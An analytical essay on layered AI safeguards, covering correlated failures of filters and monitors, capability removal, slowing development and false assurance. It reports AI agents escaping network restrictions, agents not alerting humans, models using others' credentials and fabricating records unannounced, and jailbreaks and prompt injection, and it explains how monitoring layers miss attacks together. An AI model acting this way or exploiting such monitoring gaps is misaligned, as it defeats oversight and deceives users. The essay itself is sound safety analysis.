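OpenAI starts from the fact that every measure sometimes fails. In December 2025 it said that developers "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards", according to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). It also conceded that no system could prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without badly hampering defenders. Other measures therefore have to catch the attackers whom a usable filter lets through.

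After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described different roles for three safeguards. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, security measures limit what it can reach, and monitoring detects harmful actions it attempts anyway. During training, OpenAI can keep a model off the internet. Once employees use it, the model can reach the web, staff messages and company code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. Anthropic also combines safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers and investigators who read account histories.

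The escape of 20 September supports this approach. The network restrictions failed, but the monitors raised an alarm within minutes. The off switch then failed too, so there is good reason to have a second one.

The main objection is that a determined attacker can defeat the layers one by one. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) summarises the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. In some tests, layered protections failed when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in sequence. Attackers who hid instructions in text that a model reads succeeded about half the time, given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a defence that stopped 93% of them would still let at least one of the ten through about half the time.

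Supporters reply that ten attempts leave a record. The company can ban the account or repair the filter, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5.

### What three layers add up to

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, and that each layer independently misses 10% of the rest:

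0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

About 50 times as many attacks now succeed. (The total barely changes, to about 5.0%, if each layer's 10% already includes the shared 5%.) The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Attacks that succeed if failures are independent | If 5% of attacks defeat every layer | If 1% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
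| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

With a shared weakness of 5%, adding a fourth layer stops almost no additional attacks, while reducing the shared weakness to 1% prevents about four fifths of the successful ones. The averages also understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who can look for the shared weakness and then use it every time.

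Layers can fail together when a harmful request is well disguised. A weapons question convincingly presented as vaccine research may get past the model, the classifier and a human reviewer. Layers can also share gaps in their training. Anthropic's original input and output classifiers both learned from examples that Claude wrote from the same constitution, so a danger the constitution left out would probably be missing from both classifiers' training.

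OpenAI has published safety classifiers that others can download. Fortune (2025) reports a concern that attackers who have a classifier's weights can more easily work out how to fool it. A trick that fools a popular classifier might work at every company that uses it. Publishing the classifiers also lets independent researchers find and report such tricks.

Relying on AI to guard AI may also link the guard's failures to those of the model it watches. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent it watches could have the same blind spots, or even side with the agent. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that at most six of the agents in the July incident considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI hadn't assigned those agents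 to monitor anything, so this is weak evidence about how a monitor would behave.

Layers can also depend on the same computers and people. An agent with administrator access might switch off a monitor, alter the logs and open a network connection. OpenAI says it has designed its new network controls so that breaking into one service does not by itself give an agent access to the internet. Layers are harder to separate from the people who run them. In the July tests, staff had chosen to remove or override several layers, so the agents had to get past far fewer than OpenAI had available.

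Some layers of monitoring don't multiply protection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automated monitors numbered from layer 0 to layer 3. For most activity, each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, so a miss at any layer can end the search. If three such layers each missed 10% of the attacks that reached them, together they would catch only 72.9% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). OpenAI also samples activity at random and reviews sensitive work directly, which reduces the problem, but the protection is still closer to that of one good layer than four.

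Companies could measure how independent their layers are by checking how often attacks that beat one also beat the next. This is the most important number, and a company that publishes only each layer's miss rate leaves it out. In the table's 5% example, about 41% of the attacks that got past the first layer would also get past the second, compared with 10% if the layers were independent. Anthropic made a similar measurement and found that its probe and classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did.

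### Leaving dangerous skills out

Someone who broke all of Fable 5's filters would have Mythos 5's abilities, because the filters block those abilities without removing them. A different approach is to avoid training dangerous skills into a model unless there is a strong reason to, and to release new models in stages. If a model lacked those skills, its developer could also publish the weights with less worry.

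Developers can start by removing harmful material from the training data. The International AI Safety Report found that this can reduce complex risks such as advice on weapons, according to Help Net Security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists capability limits alongside alignment, detection and access control, so companies already accept the idea in principle.

But useful and dangerous skills are often the same. A model that couldn't find software flaws couldn't have helped Mozilla repair Firefox. Deleting examples of hacking from the training data may not remove the skill. OpenAI warns that a second model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work in cyberattacks. And when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, others can often restore it with a little more training.

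A rule requiring strong justification might permit training in finding software flaws, because defenders need that skill, while keeping detailed virology out of a general coding assistant. Restricting training therefore looks more promising for biology than for hacking, although biologists would lose some help that a filter could still allow verified users.

Worry about hidden skills is a reason for caution about open models, because publishing the weights exposes whatever a model has learned. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models at the frontier but accepts that they may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous capability later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also finds that developers have no common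 standard for deciding when to release a model openly. Such a standard would be hard to write, because a model may have a dangerous capability that testing fails to reveal.

Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives people time to check it before everyone can use it. Companies now do this by giving a few customers early access. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that this achieves much, since few releases advance the frontier substantially. Mythos Preview was an exception, judging by Mozilla's results, and Anthropic's partners used the delay to repair their software. Staging makes sense for advances that large. For an open model, all the checking has to happen before the developer publishes the full weights.

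### Protecting the targets

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that a model usually lacks the context to recognise harm. A salesman and a criminal who plans to add a malicious link may ask for a persuasive email in identical words. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse where the harm would occur, for instance in email systems that scan for such links.

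These defences work against attackers who use open models or no AI at all. When attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws, Cloudflare's firewall rules protected websites whichever model, if any, the attackers had used. OpenAI supports part of this programme. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help defenders repair weaknesses before offensive AI becomes widely available. It attributes these weaknesses to long-standing problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

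However, many targets are hard to protect, as the slow patching of PHP showed, and immunity to a new virus can't be distributed like a software update. Defenders of the downstream approach can point to other places to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen, though this helps only if enough suppliers do it.

A target also lacks context that the model's provider may have. Each organisation attacked by GTG-1002 could see only its own network, while Anthropic could see the group working on many targets at once. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI knew what the attacker had written and the police knew about guns in her home, but neither knew both. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model cannot judge many requests from their wording alone, but this is also a reason for providers to look at whole accounts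 and warn the people at risk.

### Slowing development until alignment catches up

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Scaling means building more capable models, largely with more computing power.

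According to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (carrying out instructions correctly) from value alignment (keeping to acceptable principles in new, ambiguous or hostile situations). He thinks current methods can produce good behaviour under familiar conditions but don't guarantee it elsewhere. He also expects monitoring of a model's written reasoning to become less reliable as models improve. If he is right, an important safeguard will weaken as the danger grows, and adding more monitors of the same kind won't help much.

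Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that week. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", WYSO reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Coxon's estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on companies and governments to "pace the frontier".

Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei disagree about how much to trust the companies. Coxon says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly, and he is leaving the industry. Pachocki wants to continue research but make scaling depend on evidence of safety. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he says OpenAI will hold back alone when necessary, though "broader interventions are required". Amodei still expects AI to help humanity and thinks extra care is worth the time if people use that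 time well. Besides admitting outside evaluators to Anthropic, he wants companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of development. Even Coxon is optimistic about cooperation, because he thinks the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American laboratories more likely.

The obvious objection is that a company that slows down may be overtaken. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, argues that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down. It suggests that international standards and audits would entrench America's lead in law. It also accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself, because he proposes using automated AI researchers to solve alignment but says people can't reliably monitor such systems.

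Critics who accuse Pachocki of contradiction can also cite his employer's figures. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as saying that developers can steer what AI gets better at, and have so far mostly steered it towards improving itself. This partly answers the charge, since a laboratory could direct more of its research towards alignment. But the laboratory would still need a way to check an automated researcher's findings.

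In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered a more concrete answer to the problem of being overtaken. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they proposed shared capability thresholds, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is convenient, but a general score might miss a dangerous skill. For example, it might not show how far GLM-5.2 was behind Mythos Preview at hacking.

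A slowdown would also do nothing about models people already use. Customers can misuse GPT-6 Astra while its successor is delayed, and nobody can recall the open models. Slowing development can limit future danger, but companies would still need filters and monitors in the meantime.

### Do safeguards make companies take more risks?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the release of a risky model depend on its safeguards. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice. Safeguards are therefore meant to allow releases that would not otherwise happen, and they give false assurance if they work less well than the leaders believe.

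A company can also release a model too early even when it fully understands the risk, because a small safety improvement can make the release worthwhile for the developer before it is worthwhile for everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". The paper is about alignment, but the argument applies equally to filters.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring users another $1 billion in benefits. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would have to pay $20 billion.

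| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Developer's choice | Expected net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $3 billion | Hold the model back | None |
| 5% | $1 billion | Release | $2 billion loss |
| 1% | $0.2 billion | Release | $2 billion gain |

In this example, safeguards that cut the model's risk from 15% to 5% leave society worse off, because the developer now releases the model. The valley, where the developer releases the model but society is worse off, runs from 10% risk down to 3%. Making the developer pay for more of the damage or letting a regulator block the release would narrow the valley. Guest and colleagues also recommend keeping the ability to reverse a bad release, which a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights.

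To show that false assurance affected a real decision, an outsider would need to know what the company would have done without the safeguard. Internal records might show that managers planned a delay but dropped it once a filter was ready. The outsider would then need to check whether the filter worked as well as the managers had predicted. A single failure would prove little, but a series of safeguards that did worse than predicted would be good evidence. California's lawsuit might bring such records to light. It alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports.

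Fable 5 is the clearest case of a safeguard making a release possible, because Anthropic had thought existing safeguards too weak for such a capable model. It released Fable 5 with new filters even though outside testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, so it appears to have accepted a known weakness. It is less clear whether that decision was wrong, because Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found exposed only abilities that weaker models also had.

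OpenAI's internal tests provide stronger evidence of false assurance. In July, staff resumed the hacking tests after blocking the weaknesses they had found, and in September they relied on network restrictions to keep a model offline during training. Both times, staff continued risky work because they trusted a barrier that failed.

Several delays suggest that safeguards, or the lack of them, can also hold companies back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported. In August a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs remained paused because they didn't yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published after the September escape, said that developers should have to document their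 safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Most of OpenAI's pauses followed failures, so they are better evidence that the company reacts to problems than that it anticipates them. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more reassuring because tests prompted it before the public had the model. On the evidence of 2026, false assurance has done more visible damage inside laboratories than through public releases. Outsiders scrutinise releases more than internal work, and a laboratory that trusts its sandbox has less reason to ask for outside scrutiny.

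### Whether guarding a model helps to change it

Safeguards and alignment research are useful to each other in some ways. For example, researchers can use a monitor's alerts to trace faults in training. OpenAI also uses AI auditors that vary a task until a model does something wrong. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI uses such cases to improve its alignment tests and to check whether its safeguards would detect the behaviour.

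But a safeguard that blocks an action also stops researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI acknowledges this limit. Removing the safeguard can reveal more but is more dangerous, as the July tests showed. Researchers can reduce the danger by studying unguarded models in simulated environments, although the results can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested.

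The two kinds of work also compete for computers and people. Monitoring takes computing power, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it would otherwise go to alignment research. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, it gave safety and alignment jobs priority in moving to the new system, but those jobs also had to wait for a secure place to run.

Access controls would still be necessary with better alignment, because a model can faithfully follow the wrong person's instructions. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, the model did as asked and suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, whom it named. Further alignment training can teach a model to refuse such a request, but someone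 still has to decide whose instructions it should follow, and a developer could misuse a model that is perfectly loyal to that developer.
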